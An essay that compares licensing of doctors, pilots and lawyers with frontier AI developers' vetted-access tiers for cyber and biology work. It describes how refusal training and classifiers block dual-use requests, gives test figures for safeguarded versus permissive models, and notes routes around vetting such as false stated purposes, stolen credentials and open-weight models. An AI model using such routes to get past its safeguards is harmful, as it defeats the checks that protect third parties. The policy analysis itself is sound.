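# Professional licensing as a model for access to frontier AI: eligibility, scope of practice, registers and independent issuers

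## How doctors, pilots and lawyers are licensed

A professional licence is legal permission to do work that the law forbids everyone else from doing. Governments license doctors, pilots, lawyers and many others, usually after long training, one or more examinations and a background check. They can also revoke a licence. In the United States, the states license doctors and lawyers, and the federal government licenses pilots.

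Since 2026, the developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, have reserved some capabilities for users they have vetted, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, where the same knowledge can be used for protection or attack. For example, someone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or use it to break in. This vetting is similar enough to licensing that some writers propose turning it into a real licence. How similar the two are depends on what a licence consists of.

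### Licence, certification and registration

Both the public and legislatures use these words loosely. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for state governments, sorts them by whether anyone else may do the work and whether anyone else may use the title.

A licence restricts both the work and the title. Only a licensed physician may practise medicine or claim to be a physician. Certification protects only the title, so people without it may lawfully do the same work under another name. The American Association of Medical Assistants, a private body, decides who is a "Certified Medical Assistant", but assistants may lawfully work without its certification. Registration has the fewest requirements. Before starting work, people give the state their name, their address and the services they offer, but they do not have to prove their skill. States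 commonly use registration for construction contractors. Contractors who work unregistered break the law, but the state does not screen those who register.

A credential's name is a poor guide to which of these it is. A "certified nurse aide" in an American nursing home needs the certificate to do the job, so the National Governors Association treats the work as licensed. A US pilot's licence is officially a "certificate", and California's medical statute uses the same word for a doctor's licence. Both are licences in substance, because the work is illegal without them. Many doctors are also certified by their specialty's board. Employers value this certification, but the state licence is what makes it legal to practise.

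A register is the official record of who holds a licence, what it covers and whether it is in force. States keep registers of both licensed and certified people, and most patients encounter them as a public look-up page.

### The doctor

To practise medicine in California, a student first needs a degree from a medical school accredited by a recognised body. The Medical Board of California's *Application for a Physician’s and Surgeon’s License Information & Checklist* (2024) then requires a national examination, a period of supervised hospital training (residency) and a criminal record check.

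Most applicants for a medical licence take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which has three steps. American students usually sit the first two before they graduate and the third during residency, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Licensure*. Under the Medical Board of California's *Examination Requirement*, applicants have four attempts at Step 3, after which they can qualify only by a special route, and their scores expire after ten years unless the Board extends them. The examining organisation sends the scores straight to the Board, which removes one easy chance for applicants to forge them.

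A medical resident in California must obtain a Postgraduate Training License within 180 days of starting, according to the Medical Board of California's *Applying for a Physician's and Surgeon's License*. To qualify, the resident needs to have passed only the first two steps of the licensing examination. Residents can apply for the full licence after 12 months of approved residency, or 24 if they graduated from a school outside the United States and Canada. Because doctors can receive the full licence while still in training, the Board requires proof of 36 months of residency at the first renewal, signed by the programme director. If the proof does not arrive by the expiry date, the Board automatically marks the licence delinquent.

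The Board also takes her fingerprints and waits for reports from the California Department of Justice and the FBI. It can refuse her for dishonesty, unprofessional conduct, a criminal conviction, discipline by a board elsewhere or an inability to practise safely. It can also refuse her for an omission on the application form alone.

A medical licence grants very broad permission. A licensed physician in California may diagnose, prescribe, cut into tissue and use "all methods" in treating disease and injury. The licence does not distinguish between psychiatrists and surgeons; hospitals and specialty boards do that later.

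Another state might have made her wait longer, because the examination is national but each state sets its own additional requirements. In a 2024 copy of the Federation of State Medical Boards' *State-Specific Requirements for Initial Medical Licensure*, Alabama requires one year of residency for graduates of American medical schools and Alaska requires two. Both require three years for graduates of foreign schools.

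### The pilot

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses pilots nationwide under Part 61 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The usual first full licence is the private pilot certificate, whose holder may carry passengers but, with narrow exceptions, may not fly for pay. The higher commercial and airline transport certificates require far more flight hours.

The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out the conditions for an aeroplane pilot in *§ 61.103 Eligibility requirements*. An applicant must be at least 17, know English and hold a lesser certificate, normally a student pilot's. He must study the theory and pass a knowledge test, then train in the air and take a practical test. Before each test, an instructor must sign his logbook to certify that he is ready.

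The hours are specific. For a single-engine aeroplane the eCFR's *§ 61.109 Aeronautical experience* sets a minimum of 40 hours of flight time, of which at least 20 are with an instructor and 10 alone. Within the instruction he needs:

- three hours of cross-country flying;
- three hours at night, with one flight of over 100 nautical miles and ten take-offs and landings;
- three hours of flying by instruments alone;
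- three hours of preparation for the test, no earlier than the two calendar months before it.

Five of the solo hours must be cross-country, and one solo flight must cover 150 nautical miles with landings at three points. The applicant also needs three solo take-offs and landings at an airport with a working control tower. Training at an approved centre can reduce the required 40 hours to 35. The list seems to cover the situations in which new pilots get into trouble, and the applicant must have experienced each of them before he is examined.

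In the practical test, a pilot answers questions and demonstrates manoeuvres, in flight or in a simulator, before an FAA-authorised examiner. Pilots must normally hold a medical certificate too, but the eCFR's *Part 61—Certification* makes exceptions for glider and balloon pilots, and for some private pilots who fly under set limits and hold a driver's licence.

Even after passing the tests, a pilot may use the certificate only while he meets the rules on recent flying experience and health. A doctor's licence in California, by contrast, does not depend on how recently she has performed a given operation.

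### The lawyer

A future lawyer in California registers with the State Bar, a public corporation to which every lawyer licensed in the state must belong. Most applicants then earn a Juris Doctor, the American graduate degree in law. The State Bar of California's *Requirements* also allow other routes, including study in a law office. Students who take that route must take an additional examination after their first year.

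The main hurdle is the two-day California Bar Examination, which the State Bar of California writes and grades. *Admissions*, from the State Bar's annual report, lists 13,400 applicants tested. The Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination, a national test on professional ethics, has 60 multiple-choice questions and lasts two hours. Only Wisconsin and Puerto Rico did not require it in 2026, according to UDC Law's *Getting Started*, a guide for law students.

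Critics have long complained that bar examinations test memory more than practice. The "NextGen" examination, which is due to replace the current one in much of the United States, covers research, negotiation and client management as well as knowledge of the law. The National Law Review's *New Bar Exam Reflects Demands of Increasingly Complex Legal Industry* reported in 2025 that ten states and territories would be the first to give it, in July 2026, and that 41 in all had announced plans to start using it by July 2028.

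The California statute, as FindLaw prints it, requires an applicant to be at least 18 and "of good moral character", and the State Bar investigates the applicant's character. According to a State Bar chart for lawyers from other states, processing takes six to eight months and a favourable finding lasts three years. Applicants may sit the examination before receiving that finding, but they need it to be admitted. They must also show that they have obeyed any court order to support a child or other family member. This condition has little to do with legal skill, but it lets the state use the licence to make applicants pay the support they owe.

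The California Supreme Court, which has authority over the practice of law, admits lawyers in the state; the State Bar and its examiners do not. Under the State Bar of California's *Division 1. Admission to Practice Law in California*, the Committee of Bar Examiners certifies successful applicants to the court. The admission requirements include no equivalent of a doctor's residency or a pilot's solo hours, so a lawyer may take on a client the day after admission without ever having had one.

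### Where Britain differs

British doctors and lawyers go through a similar sequence of study, assessment and character checks, but the institutions differ and, more importantly, so does how much the law prohibits without a licence. The General Medical Council keeps a single medical register for the whole United Kingdom, and new graduates normally spend their first year of work with provisional registration. The Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend to be a registered doctor. It does not forbid unregistered people from treating the sick, though other laws reserve particular acts, such as prescribing certain medicines, for doctors and other listed professions. Much of British medical regulation therefore protects a title, as certification does.

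In England and Wales, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six activities to authorised people, including conducting litigation and speaking for a client in court. Anyone may sell most other legal advice. Solicitors' regulator admits them, and one of the four Inns of Court admits barristers, whereas in the United States a state's high court admits lawyers. Pilot licensing differs least from the American system, with the Civil Aviation Authority in the FAA's role.

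### Five features

The three American cases have little in common as work. As systems of permission they share five features.

| | Doctor (California) | Private pilot (United States) | Lawyer (California) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligibility | Degree, USMLE, 12 months or more of residency, criminal record check | Minimum age, 40 hours, two tests, usually a medical certificate | Legal education, bar and ethics examinations, character review |
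| Scope of practice | All of medicine | The kinds of aircraft and flying that the certificate and its ratings cover | All of law |
| Register | Medical Board's public licence look-up | FAA's records of certificate holders | State Bar's list of active licensees |
| Discipline and revocation | Medical Board | FAA | State Bar Court, as an arm of the Supreme Court |
| Issuer | Medical Board | FAA | California Supreme Court |

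Eligibility covers what an applicant must show before admission. All three professions test applicants' knowledge and also check personal attributes, such as criminal record, health or reputation for honesty. Medicine and aviation also require supervised practice. Examinations have long been used, but it is less clear whether they predict how people later behave.

Scope of practice means the set of acts that a licence permits. Of the three professions, pilots have by far the most finely divided licences. Certificates run from student to airline transport pilot, and all except the student's carry ratings for a category of aircraft, often for a class within it and sometimes for a single type. A pilot also needs an instrument rating to fly in cloud. The FAA can even set requirements for a single model. Under a special rule in the eCFR edition of Part 61, a pilot may command a Robinson R-22,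 a small helicopter with its own training hazards, only after either flying 200 hours in helicopters, including 50 in that model, or completing ten hours of training in it and getting an instructor's endorsement. Pilots who qualify by the second route must pass a review after 12 months to continue. Medical licences are narrowed only in special cases. California has a limited licence for doctors who cannot safely practise some parts of medicine because of a disability, and special permits that restrict certain foreign doctors to the hospital or medical school that sponsored them.

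The register lets other people check a licence before relying on it. A hospital can look up a surgeon before letting her operate, and national data banks help a board find out what action another state's board has taken. Without a register, revocation would change very little, because a former doctor could still show people her certificate.

Licence holders remain subject to discipline for as long as they are licensed. The three authorities can suspend or revoke a licence, and the holder can appeal. The California Courts' *State Bar of California* traces the state's full-time lawyer discipline court, the first in the country, to a reform of the late 1980s.

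The fifth feature is an issuer separate from the applicant and from anyone who profits by admitting them. Medical schools earn tuition, flying schools charge by the hour, and hospitals get a great deal of work from residents, but none of them can grant the licence. The separation is incomplete, because the issuer relies on programme directors to certify months of residency and on flight instructors to sign logbooks. It also doesn't stop people already in a profession from keeping others out, which they may profit from doing, and this is why the membership of licensing boards is disputed.

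### The ban

These licensing systems depend on practice without a licence being illegal and on somebody being able to detect it. Without the ban, a licence is only a certification, however demanding the examination.

In California, only active licensees of the State Bar may practise law, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 6125*. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 6126* gives the penalty for breaking this rule as up to a year in county jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and normally at least 90 days in jail for a second conviction. Suspended and disbarred lawyers who keep practising commit a separate crime. Practising medicine without a licence can lead to imprisonment and a fine of up to $10,000, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2052*. The offence includes diagnosing, treating, operating, prescribing or simply advertising oneself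 as a practitioner, and anyone who helps faces the same punishment. The Medical Board of California's *Enforcement Actions re Unlicensed Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2011) explains that the ban also covers corporations, with limited exceptions, so a company usually cannot avoid it by employing doctors and directing their decisions.

Aviation law also applies to employers. Under the federal statute on govinfo, the Government Publishing Office's site, a person who knowingly flies in air transportation without the right certificate, or knowingly employs such a pilot, faces up to three years in prison. The maximum is the same outside air transportation, according to govinfo's *§ 46306. Registration violations involving aircraft not providing air transportation*, and OpenJurist's *49 USC 46306* lists both flying and hiring among the offences. An airline has a great deal to lose and can check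 a certificate in minutes, so the threat of prosecuting the airline greatly reduces the need to search for unlicensed pilots.

Unlicensed practice is easiest to detect in aviation. A pilot must keep the certificate and photo identification within reach during the flight, and must show both on request to the FAA, accident investigators, airport security officials or any police officer. Doctors and lawyers face no such spot checks, but other people see their work and have reason to check it. Pharmacists see a doctor's prescriptions, and judges and opposing lawyers see a lawyer's name on court filings. Patients and clients deal with the practitioner directly and may complain. Even so, a fake doctor can practise for years, especially where patients have no one else to go to. Practising medicine in complete secrecy is nearly impossible, however, because the work requires a patient.

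### What the client cannot see

The ban restricts people who want to work and people who would gladly hire them, so it needs a justification. The traditional one is that clients lack the information to judge practitioners. A patient cannot tell a good surgeon from a bad one before the operation, and sometimes cannot tell afterwards either, because good surgeons' patients also die. People can find a good restaurant by trial and error, but not a surgeon for an operation they will have only once.

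The US Supreme Court accepted this argument in 1889 in *Dent v. West Virginia*, which upheld a state's power to require doctors to hold a licence. Justice Stephen Field reasoned that almost anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge a doctor's learning and skill, so the public has to rely on the licence. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what can happen to a market without such an assurance. If buyers cannot recognise quality, they will pay only a price that reflects average quality. The best sellers find that price too low and leave, which lowers the average quality and then the price. His main example was used cars, but he named licensing among the institutions that counteract the problem.

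Not every such market needs a ban. Certification also informs clients, but leaves them free to choose a cheaper, uncertified practitioner. The National Governors Association considers certification appropriate where the possible harm is less serious and employers understand the credential and can use it to choose. For a full licence, it cites four conditions from Nebraska. The potential harm must be great enough to justify restricting entry. Practitioners must work so independently that nobody can closely supervise them. Legislators must be able to define a scope of practice that is clearly distinct from those of other regulated professions. Most of the acts within that scope must be ones the public does not generally perform. Surgery easily meets all four conditions, but giving advice fits the last one poorly, which may be why England does not restrict most legal advice to licensed practitioners.

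Access to a frontier model raises a different fear, that the user will harm third parties, often deliberately. A user who asks a model for a working attack on a piece of software is the developer's customer, and if the attack works, he gets what he wanted. The harm falls on others, such as the hospital whose records he encrypts or the people who catch a disease he releases. They did not choose him, and better information about his qualifications would not have protected them. Incompetence still matters, since a careless security tester can bring down the system he was hired to test, but a skilled attacker could pass any cybersecurity examination that a skilled defender could. Among the requirements for doctors, pilots and lawyers, only the criminal record check and the inquiry into character bear much on intent, and they were never the main part of the process. Certification would protect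 third parties even less, because it relies on a client's informed choice, and here the client may be the attacker. Aviation is the closest of the three to this case, since an aircraft can crash into people on the ground.

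## How developers came to restrict models by user

When American politicians debated licences for frontier AI in 2023, they had in mind the companies that build the models. A developer's licence determines who may build a model but not who may use it, much as approving an aircraft manufacturer does not determine who may fly its planes. Proposals to license users have a separate history. The vetting programmes that developers now run arose mostly because their safeguards kept hindering people who defend computer systems.

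### Licences for developers

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar request. In September the senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for later bills. According to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023), a company would have needed a government licence to work on a model like OpenAI's GPT-4. It would also have had to test the model for potential harm before release, disclose failures afterwards and let independent auditors in. These duties applied to the company, and its customers would not have needed permission of their own.

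Researchers treated licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) doubted that voluntary compliance would be enough. They suggested that governments might license the deployment of frontier models, and perhaps their development, but worried that this could stifle innovation. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Gregory Smith (2024) showed how licensing could work for ChatGPT. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train the model there and another to offer it to customers.

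Tom Wheeler had run a large licensing system as chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses the use of radio frequencies. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he argued that radio licences had shut out competitors and enriched their holders, who then used their political influence to loosen their obligations. He also doubted that anyone could enforce an AI licence. The Commission had once shut down a pirate radio station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic, and he expected free, downloadable models to make "pirate AI" similarly easy. He supported the rest of Altman's proposal, the safety standards and the dedicated agency, but wanted them to cover every developer. His point about piracy also applies to user licences, because a person refused one can download an open-weight model, whose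 developer cannot control who runs it.

### Proposals to license users

A developer can restrict who uses a model only if it does not give users the model itself. Instead, it runs the model on its own or a cloud company's computers, and customers send requests through an interface, the API. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane called this arrangement "structured access". According to the summary of his paper in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026), a controlled interface lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. A developer that publishes a model's parameters loses all of these powers over the copies that people download. Structured access may require only an account and agreement to a page of terms, with the same conditions for every customer, but it also lets the developer treat customers differently.

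A 2024 proposal for an "AI driver's licence" would have legally required people to hold a licence before using an advanced model. To get one, they would have had to prove their identity, take an online course on ethical and safe use, and pass a test, a process the proponents expected to take five to twelve hours. Developers would have had to check the licence before giving anyone access. An international body such as the International Organization for Standardization would have set the requirements, independent organisations would have issued the licences, and governments would have audited both the issuers and the developers. The proponents considered separate licence classes, like those for cars and lorries, but preferred a single licence because it would be simpler and because types of model change quickly.

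This would have been a true licence, but it would have done little to prevent deliberate harm. The proponents looked at Swiss firearm licences, which require a clean criminal record, but decided against background checks for AI users because of the cost, the delay and the likely opposition. An attacker would have needed only a passport and a day or two to get a licence. The licence would also have applied to models in the high-risk category of the European Union's AI Act. That category depends on uses such as healthcare and law enforcement, so a model would not have fallen into it merely because it was good at breaking into computers.

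The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, approached the problem from the defenders' side. Its idea, "differential access", is that developers should shape access so that defenders gain more than attackers do. IAPS's *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* gives developers three options, depending on how dangerous a capability is:

- "Promote access" is for lower-risk capabilities. Anyone may use them, and the developer actively encourages important defenders to do so.
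- "Manage access" is for medium-risk capabilities, which the developer distributes in a controlled way, with priority for chosen defenders.
- "Deny by default" is for capabilities on the level of a state's own hackers. Only a few selected defenders receive them.

Under the more restrictive options, the developer assesses how securely a defender could use the capability and how many other people depend on that defender. These criteria can conflict, since a hospital is important but may not have the staff to run a powerful hacking tool safely. Unlike a licence, the scheme also leaves it to the developer to choose who gets access. A law graduate who passes the bar examination and the character review can expect to be admitted, but a defender who meets IAPS's criteria still has to be chosen.

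Toh and Jain, of the SAFE AI Foundation, propose three tiers for all AI systems. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system, meant for learning, without giving a name. Users of Tier 2 systems, meant for research and development, would have to register, and for the more capable ones they would also have to verify their identity and accept monitoring. Only vetted organisations with a suitable purpose could use the frontier models in Tier 3, and everything they did would be recorded.

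A system gets a separate tier score for its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. Its final tier is the highest of the four:

*tier = max(capability, autonomy, consequences, use and safety)*

A moderately capable system could therefore end up in Tier 3 because it works for long periods without supervision. Toh and Jain also set a limit on how widely a developer may share a system, on a scale from 0 (no access) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone). The limit may never rise as capability, autonomy or consequences increase, and may never fall as demonstrated safety improves. They give no values for it, so it can't be calculated for any actual model. All four scores describe the system and none describes the person applying for it, which is a larger gap. Toh and Jain say who should run the tiers, but very little about how that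 body would tell a defender from an attacker who applies for the same model.

### The same request from a defender and an attacker

Developers try to prevent misuse of their models in two main ways. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run separate filters, called classifiers, that check for signs of misuse and can block a conversation. Both methods assess a request largely by its content, which is often not enough in cybersecurity.

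OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code". The developer cannot tell from these words what the user will do with the flaws, or even whether the code is the user's own. Tightening a filter on such requests therefore stops more defenders as well as more attackers, while relaxing it lets more of both through. The same request is much less worrying from a bank's security team than from an anonymous account, so the developer can keep the strict filter for the public and relax it for users it has checked.

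The companies' own tests show how much the safeguards block. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or linking several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted users, completed 95 per cent. Anthropic ran a similar comparison on Claude Opus 5.5, using simulated multi-stage cyber operations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the ordinary safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the settings for approved attack-testing teams, the safeguards stopped none, and the model completed 34.

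Both companies chose tasks that closely resemble attacks, though, and a model should refuse those when the user is anonymous. The results are weak evidence of how often the safeguards obstruct routine defensive work, and other evidence is limited. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates across frontier models, but gave no figure. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) concedes that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work", although those models will still review code and repair known flaws. The companies also have a commercial motive, since a security team that keeps getting refusals may take its business elsewhere.

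### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. Individuals could verify their identity to reduce interruptions. Researchers and teams who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited approved users from stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without authorisation.

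On 14 April, OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher tiers, whose members could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less. OpenAI wrote that it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it wanted automated checks against objective criteria. But it still did much of the deciding itself for its most permissive model, which it first offered to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first participating organisations and restated the principle that access should grow with trust.

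On 10 August OpenAI added two tiers, Blue and Red, to Daybreak, its programme of models and tools for defenders. Daybreak seems to have absorbed Trusted Access for Cyber, though a customer quoted in the announcement still used the older name. Blue removes the separate filters from the general models, and Red provides models with special training for security work. The filters were the smaller obstacle for advanced tasks. With Blue access, GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's test, barely more than with the filters on. Most of the refusals came from the model's training, which a developer cannot switch off for one customer, so OpenAI trained a different model for the users it trusted most.

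### From Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic began with a model it was unwilling to sell to the public, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Simon Willison, a software developer outside the company, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

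Unlike OpenAI's pilot, Glasswing was meant to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, predicted that many other companies would have such a model within six to twelve months. This reason for restricting access is temporary, whereas the reasons for licensing surgeons are not.

The June announcement added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the original 50 or so. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. It was choosing a small number of defenders based on the importance of what they protect, an approach close to IAPS's "deny by default". But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, and it could hardly pick them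 one at a time. It also could not release the model to everyone, because it did not have strong and precise enough safeguards and knew of no other developer that did.

Anthropic tried several ways around this. Its Cyber Verification Program, which it had promised when it launched Glasswing, let security professionals apply for reduced safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. It then released the newer Mythos-class model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with dual-use cyber work blocked.

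In August Anthropic added a route that needs much less vetting. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when users can instruct a model directly, because a malicious user can try to steer it. Anthropic's product Claude Security therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background. The model scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot ask it to write an attack. This suits a company that wants its own software checked but is of little use to a professional tester, who has to try out attacks.

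On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into the Cyber Verification Program. The programme, which had offered a single level of access, now has three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. All include Mythos models. Glasswing's members moved into Specialized Access, the least restricted tier, for which the US government helps to review applicants. According to *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic's guide for applicants, the account-security requirements for Defense Access will become stricter on 15 December. Glasswing had begun as a group of partners. The merger brought Anthropic's system closer to licensing because organisations could now apply for a defined level of access under published requirements.

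Many defenders need technical help as well as permission to use a model. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that also sends engineers to the organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. It acknowledged that, although Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities, the overall risk had not yet fallen enough.

### Biology

OpenAI has applied the same approach to the life sciences. It first classed a model as highly capable in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent with additional safeguards. It later built GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and reserved it for approved users. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how OpenAI extends that access to selected agencies of the US and allied governments that work on public health and biodefence. OpenAI also funds access for outside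 developers who build defensive tools. One of them, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens synthetic DNA orders so that laboratories do not unknowingly supply someone with the parts of a dangerous organism.

Applicants for this sponsored access can come from any country, but OpenAI looks for projects with a clear public benefit, so the work matters as well as the person. Public benefit is probably easier to judge in biology than in cybersecurity, because security teams often have to build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real. People who design outbreak-warning systems rarely need to make anything that could cause an outbreak.

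## Eligibility: competence, identity and intent

Before granting a licence or approving access, an issuer can check an applicant's competence, identity and intent. The professions put most of their effort into checking competence and much less into checking intent. By contrast, developers of frontier models check identity closely, infer intent mainly from an applicant's employer and stated purpose, and set no examination.

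Both approaches assume that what an issuer learns about applicants at the start is related to how they behave later. Researchers have tested this assumption in the professions.

### What examinations predict

From the early 1990s until 2021, the Medical Council of Canada required future doctors to pass a clinical skills examination as well as a written one. Candidates saw a series of people trained to play patients, for five or ten minutes each, while a physician marked the candidate's performance against a checklist. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) covers all 3,424 doctors who took the clinical examination between 1993 and 1996 and then received licences in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005 patients had filed 1,116 complaints against these doctors, and regulators had judged 696 valid after investigating.

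Doctors whose communication scores were in the lowest quarter drew 4.26 valid complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for those in the highest quarter. After adjustment for sex, specialty, province and country of training, the lowest quarter's rate was still 52 per cent higher. The best predictor in the written examination was a set of clinical problems that tested only the decisions where a mistake could harm the patient. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on these problems drew 51 per cent more complaints overall and 77 per cent more about the quality of their care. The same difference in scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions was associated with 25 per cent more complaints overall. Scores for collecting information from patients and for solving problems, both parts of the clinical skills examination, did not predict complaints.

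These effects are real, but a low score is still a poor predictor for any one doctor. At the rates Tamblyn and colleagues found, a doctor in the lowest quarter would average one valid complaint about every 23 years of practice, and a doctor in the highest quarter one about every 40 years. The complaints also had little to do with malice. Four in five concerned communication or the quality of care, and none led to the immediate loss of a licence. The examination served its purpose as a competence test by predicting how well doctors would do the things it tested.

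British evidence supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. Doctors who trained abroad can qualify to practise in the United Kingdom through a two-part test called PLAB. *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates* covers 27,330 of them, including 1,168 referred to the regulator over a concern. Among the referred doctors, those who had needed more than one attempt at the second, practical part were 37 per cent more likely to receive a sanction. That estimate is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 1 to 85 per cent. Men were twice as likely as women to receive a sanction, a stronger effect, but a regulator could not use sex to decide whom to admit.

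### What character reviews predict

Every American state requires future lawyers to show good character. Levin (2015), in *The Folly of Expecting Evil*, knew of only two published studies of whether the information states collect for this purpose predicts later discipline. The older, from Minnesota, found a relationship, but a co-author later acknowledged that it was unscientific and had a very small sample. Levin carried out the other with Christine Zozula and Peter Siegelman. They took all 152 lawyers who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992 and later faced discipline, and compared them with a random sample of lawyers who never did.

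Of the lawyers who later faced discipline, 23.8 per cent had reported overdue credit accounts when they applied and 5.6 per cent had reported a criminal conviction, compared with 7.2 and 2.1 per cent of the others. The researchers then put all the admissions data into a statistical model and treated a predicted risk above 50 per cent as a forecast of discipline. The model flagged only 2 of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files they could find, and none of the other 1,198 lawyers.

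A lower threshold would have caught more of the 145, but it would also have flagged many lawyers who never did anything wrong, because discipline is rare. The Law School Admission Council's summary of the research, *A Study of the Relationship Between Bar Admissions Data and Subsequent Lawyer Discipline*, puts the rate at about 2.5 per cent of the 6,159 lawyers admitted in those years. If defaulting on a student loan doubled a lawyer's risk, which would be a very strong effect, 95 of every 100 applicants with a default would still never face discipline. Few regulators would reject all 100 to keep out the other five. The law professor Alan Dershowitz anticipated this problem in 1972.

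Levin also doubts that the predictors measure character. Graduates of lower-ranked law schools more often practise alone or in small firms, where lawyers are more likely to face discipline. That discipline is often for lapses such as unreturned calls, which a good secretary might have prevented. Debt may only indicate that a lawyer comes from a poorer family.

A further weakness is that much of the information came from the applicants. Connecticut relied mainly on them to report their own convictions. None of the files recorded academic misconduct, although 40 to 60 per cent of undergraduates in the late 1980s admitted to cheating. Relying on self-reporting would be a serious problem for access to AI models, because someone planning an attack has every reason to give answers that will get them approved.

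Bar character reviews reject very few people. Connecticut turned away one or two applicants a year, about 0.14 per cent. Some people may not apply because they expect to fail, but nobody knows how many, or what kind of lawyers they would have been. Illinois refused Matthew Hale, a white supremacist who later received a 40-year sentence for trying to have a federal judge killed. But Hale had openly devoted himself to inciting racial hatred, so the examiners did not have to discover what he believed.

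Predicting who will cause trouble is hard, even with records on people who already hold a licence. Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019), in *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, used data on 715,415 Australian practitioners to build an algorithm for regulators. They described identifying dangerous practitioners early as "notoriously difficult".

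### Applying for Daybreak Blue

Daybreak Blue is the lower of OpenAI's two special tiers for cybersecurity and the only one for which individuals can apply. Applicants must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. OpenAI then takes them through six steps:

1. The applicant signs in on the Daybreak page and opens a setup checklist.
2. She turns on Advanced Account Security and registers at least two secure ways of signing in. One must be a physical security key, a small device that proves to the website that its holder is present.
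3. She saves a set of recovery keys, and OpenAI signs her out of all her devices. From then on she cannot use a password or a code sent by email or text message.
4. She verifies her identity.
5. She selects the security key that she will use for Daybreak.
6. She checks whether she has access.

An outside company, Persona, handles the identity check. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, the check covers a government identity document, customer checks like those banks make, and signals such as the state of the applicant's device. The identity check links a real person to the account, and the security key protects the account from thieves. Without the key, an attacker could gain access by stealing the password of someone OpenAI had already approved. OpenAI required existing individual users to meet the same conditions by 1 October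 2026 or lose their access.

Neither completing the steps nor having a commercial contract guarantees approval. OpenAI also considers risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It may ask about an applicant's cybersecurity capabilities, but it does not test them.

A criminal with a genuine passport could complete everything on the checklist, but he would then have to get a false account of his plans past the reviewers. He would also have given OpenAI his real name, which could help the police find him later. That risk is probably the main way an identity check discourages attackers, and it works best on those the police could reach.

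OpenAI's checks for biology rely more on institutions. Its form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires a verifiable identity, a link to an organisation and the authority to apply on its behalf. The research must also fit the organisation's mission. A vaccine company that wants help with vaccines would meet this condition more easily than a property company would. The form also covers the organisation's safeguards against its own staff, such as regular reviews of who has access and background checks where appropriate. The organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI does not test the scientists' competence and seems to leave that to their employer.

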